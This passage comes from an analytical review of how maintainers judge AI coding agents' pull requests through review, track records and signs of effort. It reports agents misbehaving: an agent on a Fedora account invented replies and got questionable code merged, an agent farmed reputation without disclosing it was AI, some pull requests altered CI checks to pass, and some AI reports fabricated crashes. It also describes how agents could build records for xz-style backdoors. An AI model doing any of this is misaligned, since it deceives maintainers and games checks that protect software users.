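Which predictor is strongest also depends on which variables researchers include in the model. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) analysed the same agent pull requests but left out whether submitters merged their own work, and found that receiving at least one review was the strongest predictor of merging. Reviewers may choose to spend time on changes that already look promising, so this doesn't mean that review makes a pull request more likely to be merged.

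In Yoshioka and colleagues' models, each additional reviewer comment raised the odds of merging by 2.7% for human pull requests but lowered them by 2.8% for agent pull requests. Comments may more often mean that a change needs a lot of correction when an agent wrote it than when a human did.

Averages across agents hide large differences. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged agent pull requests by hand and found that 79.1% had gone in without any visible exchange of feedback or changes by a reviewer. Such involvement was visible in 29 of 49 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot but only 1 of 167 by Codex. Nachuma and Zibran found that the median time to a decision was less than an hour for Codex's pull requests and 13 hours for Copilot's. Perhaps many operators checked Codex's work before opening the pull request, while Copilot's operators did more of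 their checking in public. If so, the difference reflects where people checked the code more than how carefully they did so.

### Agent work that no human visibly reviews

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of the agent pull requests in popular AIDev projects had no recorded review. AI systems were the only reviewers of another 23%, leaving 16% with visible human participation. These figures include pull requests that projects rejected or had not yet decided on.

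Much of this seems to reflect which projects use agents, not special treatment of agents' work. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, people visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agent ones and 30.8% of the human ones. But about 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI system, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human pull requests. Counting human comments would therefore overstate how much people evaluate agents' code.

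The records can also understate human checking. A maintainer may read a change and merge it without commenting, and Duma and colleagues couldn't distinguish these changes from ones nobody read. They also didn't measure code quality, so the study can't show whether changes without a recorded review caused more problems.

When an agent writes the code, it is unclear what counts as an independent review. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the developer who ran the agent, while 21.5% of human pull requests were examined only by their author. Agents' work therefore gets less independent review than human work if the developer who ran the agent counts as the author, but more if that developer counts as a reviewer.

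Recorded approvals have a similar problem, because when agents act through people's accounts, an approval from a person's account may not show that the person read the change. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where agents act this way and the company uses approvals as evidence that it has followed its review rules.

Findings also differ on whether human review of agents' work is becoming stricter. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the level for human-written pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. This suggests that some projects first merged agents' work without human review and later applied their normal process to it.

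Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, found signs that individual reviewers were becoming more lenient. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests between January and July 2025. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from reviewers' first tenth of reviews to their last. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) also found, using AIDev data, that reviewers approved more as they gained experience, even after accounting for the date and the size of the change.

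Reviewers became more lenient with agents' work relative to human work, not just more lenient overall. Yu and colleagues found that in January 2025 the approval rate was 30.7% for agents' work and 37.8% for human work in the same projects. By June, the rate for agents' work was about 10 percentage points higher than the rate for human work. This is roughly the opposite of what the survey would suggest, although these reviewers had chosen, or been asked, to review agents' work repeatedly and may not be typical.

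The two trends could both be real, because a project can review more of its agents' pull requests while reviewing each one less closely. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation for their results is habituation, in which reviewers inspect less after many uneventful approvals. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good agents would approve more but inspect just as carefully. That argument is fairly weak, since reviewers would also leave fewer comments if the code had fewer problems, and checking reliable work less closely can be reasonable. The four agents they analysed individually all received updates during 2025, and the researchers did not directly measure whether the agents' code had improved.

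## Reputation and the record of merged work

A reputation is a record of someone's past behaviour that others consult before deciding how to deal with them. On GitHub, anyone can see a contributor's earlier public pull requests and which were merged. Most respondents to the survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough* said they consider this record when reviewing human work.

If maintainers merged an author's earlier changes, the next one is probably good too, provided that the same author is still behind the account and the earlier merges reflected the quality of the code. Reviewers may also assume that few people would build such a record just to misuse it, because it takes real work to earn and its owner would be sorry to lose it. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues note that researchers studied contribution history mainly on the assumption that humans wrote and owned the code.

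### Records of an account, a model and an operator

Suppose the leap-year fix comes from an account with 40 merged pull requests. The account's owner wrote all 40 by hand and has since started giving bug reports to a coding agent. That record is good evidence of her programming skill, but the quality of the new fix depends on the agent's skill and on how carefully she checks its output.

The model has a record too: the changes it has written for all its users. A maintainer who has seen hundreds of these changes has some evidence about the quality of the next one, even if a stranger submits it. But the model's record mixes the work of careful and careless operators, and a product can keep its name after its developer replaces the model.

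An operator's record would cover how well a person chooses tasks for agents, instructs them and checks the results. Reviewers would probably most like to know this, since the operator usually decides what to submit, but it is also the hardest information to find. Operators can work through several accounts, and a list of merged pull requests doesn't show which ones the operator read before submitting them.

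Products also differ in whose account they use. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li et al., 2026) found that Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from bot accounts, so one account's history can combine work from many operators. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code submit through the operator's own account, so the agent's work is added to that person's existing record.

### Whether the same author is behind the account

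In May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for the Linux system Fedora, reviewed the bug-tracker history of contributor Nathan Giovannini. He concluded that "some kind of agentic AI system" had been working there unsupervised, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*. The Linux news site LWN reported in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* that the agent had reassigned bugs, invented replies and persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into Anaconda, Fedora's installer. Giovannini (2026) wrote to the project that someone had compromised his credentials and that he had not taken these actions.

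The code shipped in an Anaconda release on 26 May, the day before Williamson raised the alarm, and stayed in until the next release on 2 June. The Context (2026), which gives these dates, also reports LWN's conclusion that an agent using an account with a legitimate history has a good chance of persuading busy maintainers. The evidence that an intruder was responsible is largely Giovannini's own statement. Whether or not there was an intruder, the account's history did not describe the work of the author the maintainers were dealing with.

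Giovannini promised to add the word "NATCIOS" to anything he had personally verified. That might help his colleagues sort through the earlier activity, but he announced it on project mailing lists, so anyone who later gained control of the account could use the word too.

Attackers could exploit the trust placed in other accounts before coding agents existed. Filippo Valsorda's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* describes an attack on the software tool Rspack in which the attackers obtained a maintainer's access token, a credential that lets a program act as the maintainer. In another case, Kong Ingress Controller had restricted an automated process to trusted users, but attackers got around this by impersonating Dependabot, a bot that proposes routine updates.

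Coding agents make it possible for the author behind an account to change without the account being stolen. When an operator lets an agent submit through a personal account, the username and credentials stay the same, and the agent benefits from the account's history. This is probably far more common than hijacking, and much of the time it does no harm. But a reviewer who skims a change because the account's owner has been careful for years may be wrongly assuming that someone took the same care with this one.

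### Whether merges reflect quality

Qi and colleagues studied 1,262 pull requests in which six coding agents tried to make software faster or less wasteful. These pull requests suit the question well because their descriptions often promise a benefit that others can measure. They came from 582 projects, each with more than 100 stars (bookmarks from GitHub users), and date from October 2025 or earlier. By the time of the study's snapshot, 1,105 had closed, and 57% of those had been merged.

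Acceptance rose with the agent's track record, which the researchers defined as the number of pull requests by the same agent that the project had already merged:

| The agent's history in the project | Share of closed fixes merged |
|---|---|
| Project had never seen the agent | 37% |
| Project had seen the agent but merged nothing from it | 31% |
| 1–4 earlier merges | 51% |
| 5–19 earlier merges | 58% |
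| 20 or more earlier merges | 70% |

This pattern could mean that maintainers learn to trust an agent as it proves itself, but it would also appear if projects simply differed in how willing they are to merge. Suppose one project always merges 90% of agents' pull requests and another always merges 20%. After 30 submissions to each, the first has merged about 27 and the second about six. Every pull request with 20 or more earlier merges was then submitted to the first project, so acceptance in that group is 90%, even though no maintainer has become more trusting.

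Qi and colleagues found strong signs of this. For each fix, they calculated the share of other agent pull requests the project had merged before the fix arrived. Projects that had merged at most 40% accepted 33% of the fixes, while projects that had merged over 90% accepted 84%. The merge rate and the track record overlap so much that the researchers couldn't separate their effects, and they treat the track record as a measure of history rather than of trust.

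The characteristics of the fixes themselves explained less about which ones were accepted. Once the researchers accounted for the agent and the project's history, they detected no association between acceptance and the type of inefficiency a fix addressed, whether it included tests, or whether it came with a measurement. Merged fixes did tend to replace code instead of adding to it. Deletions made up 26% of their changed lines, compared with 15% in rejected fixes. This difference also held within individual agents and within individual projects.

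Many merges show no sign that a second person judged the fix. The agent's operator merged 81% of the merged fixes written by Codex, 95% of Cursor's and 84% of Claude Code's. Operators merged 306 of these fixes in total, 209 of them within an hour, and 97% of those 209 have no written comment from a human.

One example is a 19-line fix by Codex to wavesurfer.js, a library that displays audio. It was supposed to save a spectrogram's data so that zooming would not require recalculating it. The project's owner merged it after four minutes. The new code checks a stored value that it never sets, so it repeats the calculation every time it draws decoded audio. The fix still adds one to a count of merges, just as a working fix would.

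Human records have the same weakness. Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all by Devin, with 953 human ones in five projects. The projects merged 41% of the agent pull requests and 80% of the human ones, but many human authors had merged their own work without anyone else's approval. When only merges by someone other than the author were counted, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for humans. A contributor's merge rate therefore depends heavily on whether they have merge rights.

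In one of these projects, crewAI, Devin proposed deleting two lines that it said duplicated some text. A maintainer's account posted an automated AI review, nobody approved the change, and Devin closed it for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. The same edit counts as a failure in Devin's record and a success in the developer's, though one case can't show why people responded differently.

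### What rerunning the fixes showed

To find out whether merged fixes worked, Qi and colleagues reran 30 of them. They built each program before and after the fix and timed the same operation at three workload sizes, running each version 12 times at each size. A fix passed if it cut the typical time by at least 5% at the largest size and achieved any specific speed-up claimed in its description.

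Eighteen of the 30 passed. Three made the program faster but fell short of the promised figure, six gained less than 5% or nothing, and three made the program slower. The workload often affected the result. One fix to a Java library was 9% slower than the old code on the four items in its own test, but 4.8 times as fast on 600 items.

Fourteen of the fixes also changed what the program did in ways their descriptions didn't mention. In ten of those, the new code failed or gave different results on inputs the function was meant to handle. For example, a change to a rate limiter, which blocks users who send too many requests, let a blocked user back in once more than 1,024 users were active. The Java fix could fail to find an item if someone had added the items in descending order, an error the project later corrected.

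In 17 of the 28 cases where the accompanying tests could run on the old code, they passed there too, so they would not have exposed a missing improvement.

The failure rate may be higher in this sample than among merged fixes generally, because the researchers chose fixes that they could build and measure in isolation, which favoured small changes whose gains easily disappear. Current agents may also do better than the ones studied. But the results show that people merged fixes that didn't produce the intended gains, and each merge still adds to the agent's track record.

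Rejection was also an imperfect guide to whether a fix worked. Qi and colleagues reran 23 rejected fixes whose descriptions included a measurement. Six achieved at least half the claimed improvement (or, where the description gave no number, ran at least 1.2 times as fast), four achieved a smaller part of it and 13 achieved none. One of the failures made a database query 80 times slower, while one of the successes cut a chart's redraws by a factor of 37.

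Qi and colleagues found that 18 of 30 merged fixes succeeded, compared with six of 23 rejected ones, but they warn against concluding that maintainers can tell good fixes from bad. The gap could come from the method, because they selected the two groups differently, timed the rejected fixes only three times per version, judged them by a different rule, and in 16 cases had an AI agent design the workload.

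Another of their tests gives somewhat better evidence that merging indicates quality. They gave a language model 40 pairs of fixes, each pair by the same agent in the same project, with one merged and one rejected. Without being told the outcomes, the model chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, usually describing it as simpler or easier to trust. Some of the outcomes may have been in the model's training data, and some merged fixes had probably improved during review. Still, the result suggests that maintainers prefer the changes a careful reader would prefer, which is some evidence of quality even though nobody has measured the speed-up.

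Qi and colleagues also cite Cynthia and colleagues (2026), who examined 1,210 merged pull requests for ordinary bug fixes and found that a merge was a weak indicator of the code's quality afterwards. A list of merges is therefore weak evidence of quality for both human and agent contributors, and it is weakest when operators have merged their own agents' work.

### Cheap names and the limits of punishment

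A record can also encourage good behaviour by giving its owner something to lose, but less so if the owner can easily start again under another name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, modelled this problem in an online community where strangers meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gains 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything.

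When nobody can change names, the community can sustain cooperation by having people cheat anyone who misbehaved in the previous round. Free name changes make this threat useless, because a cheat can return as a newcomer. In theory, everyone could deter cheating by agreeing to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but one accidental offence would then end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway because they hope to become established themselves. A member who changes names is treated as a newcomer again. Friedman and Resnick give the example of new sellers on eBay, who may have to accept lower prices until they have built up good feedback.

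The dues fall on honest newcomers as well as on returning cheats. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large community with free name changes and occasional mistakes. If a share α of members leaves each round, the best achievable average payoff is close to 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under full cooperation. With 10% leaving each round, that is about 0.95, a modest loss that falls mainly on newcomers.

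Their argument implies a limit on how much a project can punish a contributor by banning an account. Because the owner can build a new record instead of giving up the benefits of having one, the punishment can be no greater than the value of the record or the effort needed to rebuild it, whichever is smaller.

Suppose a good record saves its owner 50 hours of waiting and answering questions. A person who would need 200 hours to build another would lose those 50 hours of savings if banned, since rebuilding the record would take longer than it saves. An operator whose agent can build another with two hours of supervision would lose only those two hours. The threat of a ban is therefore 25 times as strong for the person, assuming that nobody connects the operator's new account with the old one and that the ban doesn't damage the operator's name or employer.

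Projects might respond by requiring more accepted work before trusting a newcomer. In Friedman and Resnick's model, established members gain part of what newcomers lose in dues. In code review, however, dues also create work for established members, because somebody has to read each submission. With an agent, an operator can spend a minute on a change that takes a maintainer half an hour to check. Raising the dues could then take up more of the project's time than the newcomer's.

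Friedman and Resnick also consider entry fees, but a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats would exclude honest people with little money. They prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per community. A trusted intermediary would check that the person had not already received one, using a cryptographic method that hides the person's name in the community from the intermediary. This could restrict an operator to one name however many agents they ran, but it wouldn't show whether the operator or an agent had written a particular change.

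### A record built in two weeks

In early 2026, an AI agent calling itself Kai Gritun began contributing to open-source projects. Sarah Gooding reports in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*, a post for the security company Socket, that the agent opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks of creating its GitHub account. Several went into major projects, including the build tool Nx. The agent did not disclose on GitHub that it was an AI.

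In an email to Nolan Lawson, a Socket developer who maintains the database PouchDB, the agent disclosed that it was autonomous and cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw", an open-source AI agent project, as a credential. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) calls the agent's activity "reputation farming" and reports Socket's warning that such activity could help prepare later attacks on important software.

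The Kai Gritun case shows how quickly an agent can build a record. It doesn't show that the operator planned an attack, and some of the changes may have been useful. The agent averaged about seven pull requests a day and barely more than one per repository. A maintainer would usually have seen a contributor with no history in the project but plenty of recent activity elsewhere, much like an energetic human newcomer. If a project had banned the account, the operator could apparently have rebuilt most of the record in another two weeks.

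A human attacker has already put much more work into building a record, then used it to plant a backdoor in widely used software. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) follows someone using the name Jia Tan, who sent a first, harmless patch to xz, a compression library that many Linux systems depend on, in October 2021. Jia Tan went on to contribute real improvements and could add code directly by December 2022, 14 months after the first patch. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid the backdoor in files that looked like ordinary test data. It would have let the attacker run commands on affected machines without logging in. The developer Andres Freund discovered it about five weeks later.

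The attacker also appears to have used easily created pseudonyms to support Jia Tan. Other accounts complained that Jia Tan's patches were taking too long and urged Lasse Collin, the maintainer, to hand over some control. Collin replied that xz was an unpaid hobby project and that his capacity was limited, partly by long-term mental health problems. The email addresses behind the complaints appeared nowhere else on the internet, and Cox thinks they were probably fakes created to pressure Collin.

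Cox says the early patches he lists seem fine even in retrospect. Jia Tan's record was therefore accurate about skill but badly misleading about intent, and checking the early contributions more closely would not have helped. The prospect of losing the record did not deter the attacker either, because the name was expendable and its value lay in the access it could provide for the backdoor.

An agent could do much of the routine work that Jia Tan put into xz. It could do so in many projects at once, so an attacker could succeed even if most of the attempts failed. But an agent can't shorten a project's waiting period. If a project gives nobody merge rights before a year of contributions, an attacker still has to wait a year, although they could maintain a hundred accounts in the meantime. A long history of contributions is therefore harder to fake than a large number of merges, but it no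 longer implies that a person spent that time working.

### Contributor scores

2ndSetAI's tool *Good Egg* scores each pull request's author based on their history across GitHub. Its developers argue that AI has made it trivial to generate pull requests in bulk, and they offer the score as an alternative to asking people to vouch for newcomers.

Good Egg's first version analysed the network of projects an author had contributed to. The second combined this with account age and merge rate, which is the share of an author's pull requests that were merged, excluding those still open. The current default uses only merge rate. It also warns maintainers about accounts less than a year old, but the warning doesn't change the score. Good Egg doesn't score authors who already have a merged pull request in the project.

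Anyone can raise their merge rate by choosing permissive projects. In Qi and colleagues' data, the acceptance rate was 84% in the most permissive projects and 33% in the least permissive. Good Egg's default thresholds are 0.7 for high trust and 0.3 for medium trust. If Good Egg applies these thresholds directly to the merge rate, agents doing similar work could be rated high or medium trust depending on which projects they submitted it to.

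The cases above would also have been difficult for Good Egg. Kai Gritun would have received the warning about new accounts, and its score would have depended on how often projects had closed its pull requests. A hijacked account keeps its owner's merge rate. If xz had used Good Egg and accepted Jia Tan's patches as pull requests, the tool would have stopped scoring Jia Tan after the first merge, about two years before the backdoor.

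A second product, Superagent's *Contributor Trust*, focuses on malice. It weights identity at 25%, behaviour at 45% and the content of contributions at 30%, and subtracts points for evidence of malicious intent in past pull requests. Security flaws and incomplete checks don't lower the score without evidence of deception or a hostile aim. This sensibly avoids treating clumsy people as attackers, but an honest operator whose agent regularly submits faulty code could still score well.

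There is some evidence that a contributor's wider record predicts whether projects will accept their work. In a master's thesis on human contributors, Meijer (2023) found that experience elsewhere in a software ecosystem was associated with acceptance. Meijer's model had an F1 score of 0.92 overall and 0.83 for first-time contributors. F1 combines the share of predicted acceptances that were correct with the share of actual acceptances that the model predicted, and a perfect score is 1.

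A model can get a high F1 score with little skill when most pull requests are accepted. If projects accept 72%, as in Tsay and colleagues' sample, predicting acceptance every time scores 0.84. How much skill the 0.83 for first-time contributors shows therefore depends on how often their pull requests are accepted. Prediction was also weaker for them than overall, and they are the contributors maintainers most need help judging.

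Good Egg's developers also cite merge rates when describing their validation data, where newer accounts had lower rates. Predicting merges can help a maintainer guess what other maintainers would do, but the prediction also reproduces their mistakes. A better test would track changes after merging and check whether those from high-scoring contributors needed fewer fixes or reversals. For agents, the test would also have to record which model wrote each change and who ran the model, because a single account's score can combine the work of several models and the account's owner.

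## Effort and the look of careful work

A newcomer has no track record, but their pull request can show signs of the work behind it. Suppose a newcomer's leap-year fix follows the project's style, the description explains why the old code mishandled 29 February, new tests cover that date, and the newcomer answers a reviewer's question within the hour. These signs don't prove the fix is correct, but until recently each was hard to produce without understanding the problem. The newcomer had to read some of the project's code to match its style, and had to know which inputs went wrong to write useful tests. A quick, relevant answer suggested that they still had the details in mind.

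These signs used to meet Spence's condition because good authors could produce them with less effort than others. A coding agent removes most of that difference, since someone who understands the bug and someone who is guessing can type the same request and get tidy code, an explanation and tests. Abigail Cabunoc Mayes, who works with open-source communities at GitHub, writes that clean code and fast turnaround used to mean someone had spent time understanding a project, but AI can now generate them in seconds. She describes a maintainer who spends 45 minutes writing an encouraging reply to a polished pull request and then hears nothing back.

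Some effort still matters, mainly reading and testing what the agent wrote. But if a careful operator checks an agent's fix and finds nothing wrong, they submit exactly what a careless one would, so the reviewer can't tell whether anyone checked it.

### What happened to written job proposals

Economists have measured a similar loss in hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site added its own tool for writing proposals.

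The researchers had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mainly on how well the applicant had tailored it to the job. Near-copies of an applicant's other proposals got no credit for tailoring. They measured effort as the time between opening the job post and applying. This averaged about 90 seconds before ChatGPT, so even a small effort can make a signal informative.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
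|---|---|---|
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a proposal one standard deviation better | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Average proposal score | 5.16 | 7.50 overall; 11.88 with the site's AI tool |
| Proposals that took longer to write | Scored higher | Scored lower if the applicant used the site's AI tool |
| Change in a hired worker's chance of a five-star completion, per extra point | +1.7 percentage points | None detected |

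The later figures for completed work are based on 1,659 hires, compared with 8,185 before, but the margin of error still excludes an effect as large as the earlier one. Other things also changed, including the average number of applications per job, which more than doubled. Galdin and Silbert call this part of their evidence suggestive. After tailoring stopped predicting results, employers still favoured well-tailored proposals to some extent, perhaps out of habit.

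To estimate how the loss affects hiring, they built a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and removed the proposals from it. Employers in the simulation hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. This is the extreme case, in which proposals reveal nothing. Relying on reputation instead didn't help employers much, because workers' visible characteristics, including their standing on the site, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

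An employer has to choose whom to hire before any work exists, whereas a code reviewer already has the code and can check it. Reading the code closely limits the damage from unreliable signs of effort, but reviewers have used those signs to decide when close reading is needed. Freelancers who spent longer on their applications were still more likely to earn five stars after AI tools spread, even though employers could no longer infer that time from the text. This probably applies to code as well, since an hour spent checking an agent's fix is likely to be as useful and as hard for a reviewer to detect.

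### Pull requests that maintainers call slop

Some maintainers are now suspicious of contributions that look AI-generated, and they call low-value AI-generated work "slop". In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" in their titles or labels. After removing 173 false matches, they had 1,786 pull requests, opened between July 2024 and July 2026. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July.

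Projects merged 11 of them (0.6%). They closed the unmerged ones after a median of about six hours. Only 13.9% of the authors disclosed at the outset that they had used AI, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. The researchers also recorded the reasons maintainers gave for flagging or closing each one, sometimes several per pull request. These were the ten most common entries:

| Maintainers' reason | All projects | Without the two most affected |
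|---|---|---|
| None given | 439 | 100 |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | 90 |
| Change made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | 99 |
| "Looks AI to me", with no other reason | 117 | 79 |
| Change had no value | 92 | 73 |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 87 |
| Author's profile | 82 | 68 |
| Duplicated another open pull request | 76 | 48 |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 64 |
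| Did not fix the underlying problem | 64 | 56 |

The merge rate is not evidence that AI-looking work is bad, because the researchers found these pull requests through the maintainers' labels, and maintainers rarely merge something they have just called slop. The sample excluded AI-written changes that maintainers liked. Among the efficiency fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, projects merged 57% of agents' closed pull requests, although the operators themselves approved many of those.

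The study is also narrow because the flagged pull requests came from only 76 of the 10,000 projects, and about 42% came from two of them, the machine-learning library Transformers and the Python package Click. The true number of such pull requests is probably higher, since other maintainers may use different words or close them without a label.

The reasons for rejection are more useful than the merge rate. Many concern faults that a maintainer could find in anyone's work, such as a fix that doesn't solve the problem. "Looks AI to me" is different because it would apply equally to a correct change. The study also can't show how often that judgement was right. Raskin and colleagues are somewhat reassured that only 4.1% of authors protested, but a human newcomer whose work a stranger has called slop might leave without protesting.

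The flagged pull requests were unremarkable in size. The median one changed 37 lines in two files, and the researchers note that the median was also two files in Gousios and colleagues' data from before AI coding tools. Two-thirds of the flagged pull requests linked to a related issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests), so this sign of preparation doesn't rule out slop either.

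### Whether AI-looking work is bad work

Looking AI-made is a useful warning sign only if it is more common in bad work than in good. The sign becomes less useful as more good authors use AI. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal library SwiftTerm, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests, 50 good and 50 bad, and 80 look AI-made, including all the bad ones. Rejecting everything that looks AI-made would stop all 50 bad changes but also discard 30 of the 50 good ones. If the look were equally common in both groups, the rule would reject 40 good and 40 bad changes, which is no better than rejecting 80 at random. Operators can also tell an agent to write tersely, which may let careless work escape the rule.

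The curl project, which makes a data-transfer program with billions of installations, is a good test because the reports it received kept looking AI-made while their quality changed. These were reports of security vulnerabilities, not pull requests, but they make similar demands on maintainers. Daniel Stenberg (2026), who leads the project, examines an early example in his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports*. The faulty function it described did not exist, and its author had invented the crash and the debugger output that seemed to show it.

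Even then, signs of AI use were an imperfect guide to a report's quality. In a weekly email in December 2025, Stenberg called two of that week's six reports obvious slop but noted that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

curl ended its bug bounty, which paid for valid reports, on 1 February 2026. In *High-Quality Chaos*, published that April, Stenberg (2026) wrote that slop had stopped being a problem in March. Judging by the wording and the detailed duplicates, almost every report now used AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and curl was confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, before slop surged. Better AI may not be the only cause, since ending the bounty may have driven away people who sent junk hoping for money. But in what Stenberg called an unscientific poll, people from more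 than 20 other projects reported the same trend.

By October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) described AI-assisted reports as typically accurate, "even if much too wordy", and argued that ignoring them would leave users exposed to real flaws. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, many with suggested patches. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the project confirmed five and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, so a reviewer who rejected every report for looking AI-made would have missed 41 real problems (91%). Three of the others weren't bugs. The last was completely wrong, and accepting its patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

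Better reports can also take longer to handle. A maintainer can quickly dismiss a report about an invented function, but according to Stenberg's slides, assessing a report takes hours to days. The project refused vulnerability reports for all of July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest, which Stenberg called possibly its best decision in a long while.

Pull requests to curl have been less consistent. In his email of 24 October 2026, Stenberg described a steep rise in AI-assisted changes of uneven quality, many with "word salad" explanations. He suspected that some contributors didn't understand what their agents had produced, and the project cut the number of pull requests each person could have open. So within one month at one project, the submissions that looked AI-made included mostly accurate vulnerability reports and code changes of mixed quality.

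### Better code and tired reviewers

Other maintainers' accounts are similarly mixed. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) says the first AI-written fixes he saw patched over symptoms and weren't worth merging. Over the past year, the fixes have become roughly right, and people who once sent him only bug reports now send detailed pull requests. He is grateful for this, although the code often needs more work.

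Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain the database engine DataFusion and related projects, writes in *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects* (2026) that the number and size of pull requests have overwhelmed him over the last 12 months. Many come with long descriptions of the code but little about the problem it solves. Some contributors have opened more than ten in a day. He now often takes weeks to respond to established members of the community.

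The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. De Icaza mostly describes how good the code is, while Lamb describes how much of his time it takes, and average quality can rise even as the total amount of poor work grows. De Icaza also runs two AI review tools before reading a patch line by line, and sometimes finishes an absent contributor's work himself. He acknowledges that larger projects, such as the game engine Godot, have more reason to protect their reviewers. Both accounts are impressions rather than measurements, but both maintainers object to contributors who can't discuss their own changes.

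De Icaza also shows how suspicion of AI code can penalize contributors who disclose that they used AI. He offered Godot a small bug fix that his team had already used in production, and he disclosed his AI workflow. The project rejected the fix under its AI rules. He argues that such rules encourage others to hide their use of AI. If they do, the contributors who disclose it may be more careful than average, and rejecting their work would exclude some of the better AI-written changes.

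### What reviewers find credible in a newcomer

Most reviewers say they don't reject AI-looking work outright. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman and colleagues asked how people handle newcomers' pull requests that look like one-off AI submissions. 12.6% would close those that appeared to be unedited AI output, while 55.6% would ask the contributor to show that they understood the change. The same 239 practitioners appear to have answered the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, since both papers report 261 responses, the same exclusions and the same recruitment. The two papers should count as one survey.

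Respondents also rated ten cues that might make a newcomer's AI-authored pull request credible. The share who called each one highly or extremely influential was:

- 82.4% for a professional response to initial feedback;
- 81.2% for testing evidence beyond "it works for me";
- 77.8% for appropriate scope;
- 71.5% for responding to failed automated tests or comments from bots;
- 23.4% for an active GitHub profile;
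- 21.3% for a stated intention to keep contributing.

The popular cues all concern the change under review, and a reviewer can check them to some extent. Preferring them seems sensible, since agents can fill a profile with activity in a couple of weeks, as the Kai Gritun case showed. But the survey measured what respondents said would influence them, not which cues predict good work. Some maintainers also give profiles more weight than these ratings suggest. Lamb now favours accounts over a year old with a reasonable history elsewhere, and maintainers in the slop study cited the author's profile 82 times.

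### Whether an agent can supply the same cues

An agent can produce all four of the popular cues. The most popular one, a professional response to feedback, may already be losing its value. Lamb often receives what look like unedited AI replies within minutes of commenting, so a fast answer can now suggest less human involvement. De Icaza describes contributors who paste a maintainer's comments into a chatbot and post its reply.

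Rahman and colleagues argue that responding well to feedback is hard without understanding the change. This may still be true, but the agent can now have that understanding instead of the operator. If a reviewer asks whether the leap-year fix handles the year 1900 and gets a correct, specific answer, the answer is some evidence about the fix, whether the agent or the operator wrote it. It is much weaker evidence that the operator could repair the code next year or would learn from a maintainer's advice.

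Evidence of testing is easy to invent if nobody reruns the tests. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, quote a maintainer who received AI-generated "screenshots" of an interface that did not exist. A test the reviewer can run is better evidence than a picture of one passing because the reviewer can check it, regardless of how much effort went into writing it.

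An operator can get a small change by asking for one, and an agent can keep revising its code until the automated tests pass. Even then, a pass can be misleading, as Raskin and colleagues found flagged pull requests that had edited or removed the configuration of a project's automated checks in order to pass.

Signals that take a person's time are harder to automate. Edward Yang, in *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, proposes giving each outside contributor one chance at free attention, after which they would have to offer "some more costly signal", though he doesn't say what it should be. Lamb gives priority to people who use the software, because they know which changes are useful and have a reason to see them through. De Icaza treats every pull request as evidence that a real user had a problem. That inference is weaker when an agent wrote the pull request. He once found a copy of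 SwiftTerm in which someone had apparently set an agent to fix all of the open issues, whether or not they affected that person.

Live conversation takes even more effort, and Mayes reports that in-person coding events are thriving as a way for maintainers to check whether people understand what they propose. These events also take maintainers' time and exclude newcomers who can't travel. Anyone can submit a written explanation, but an agent could have written it.

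## Consistency from one task to the next

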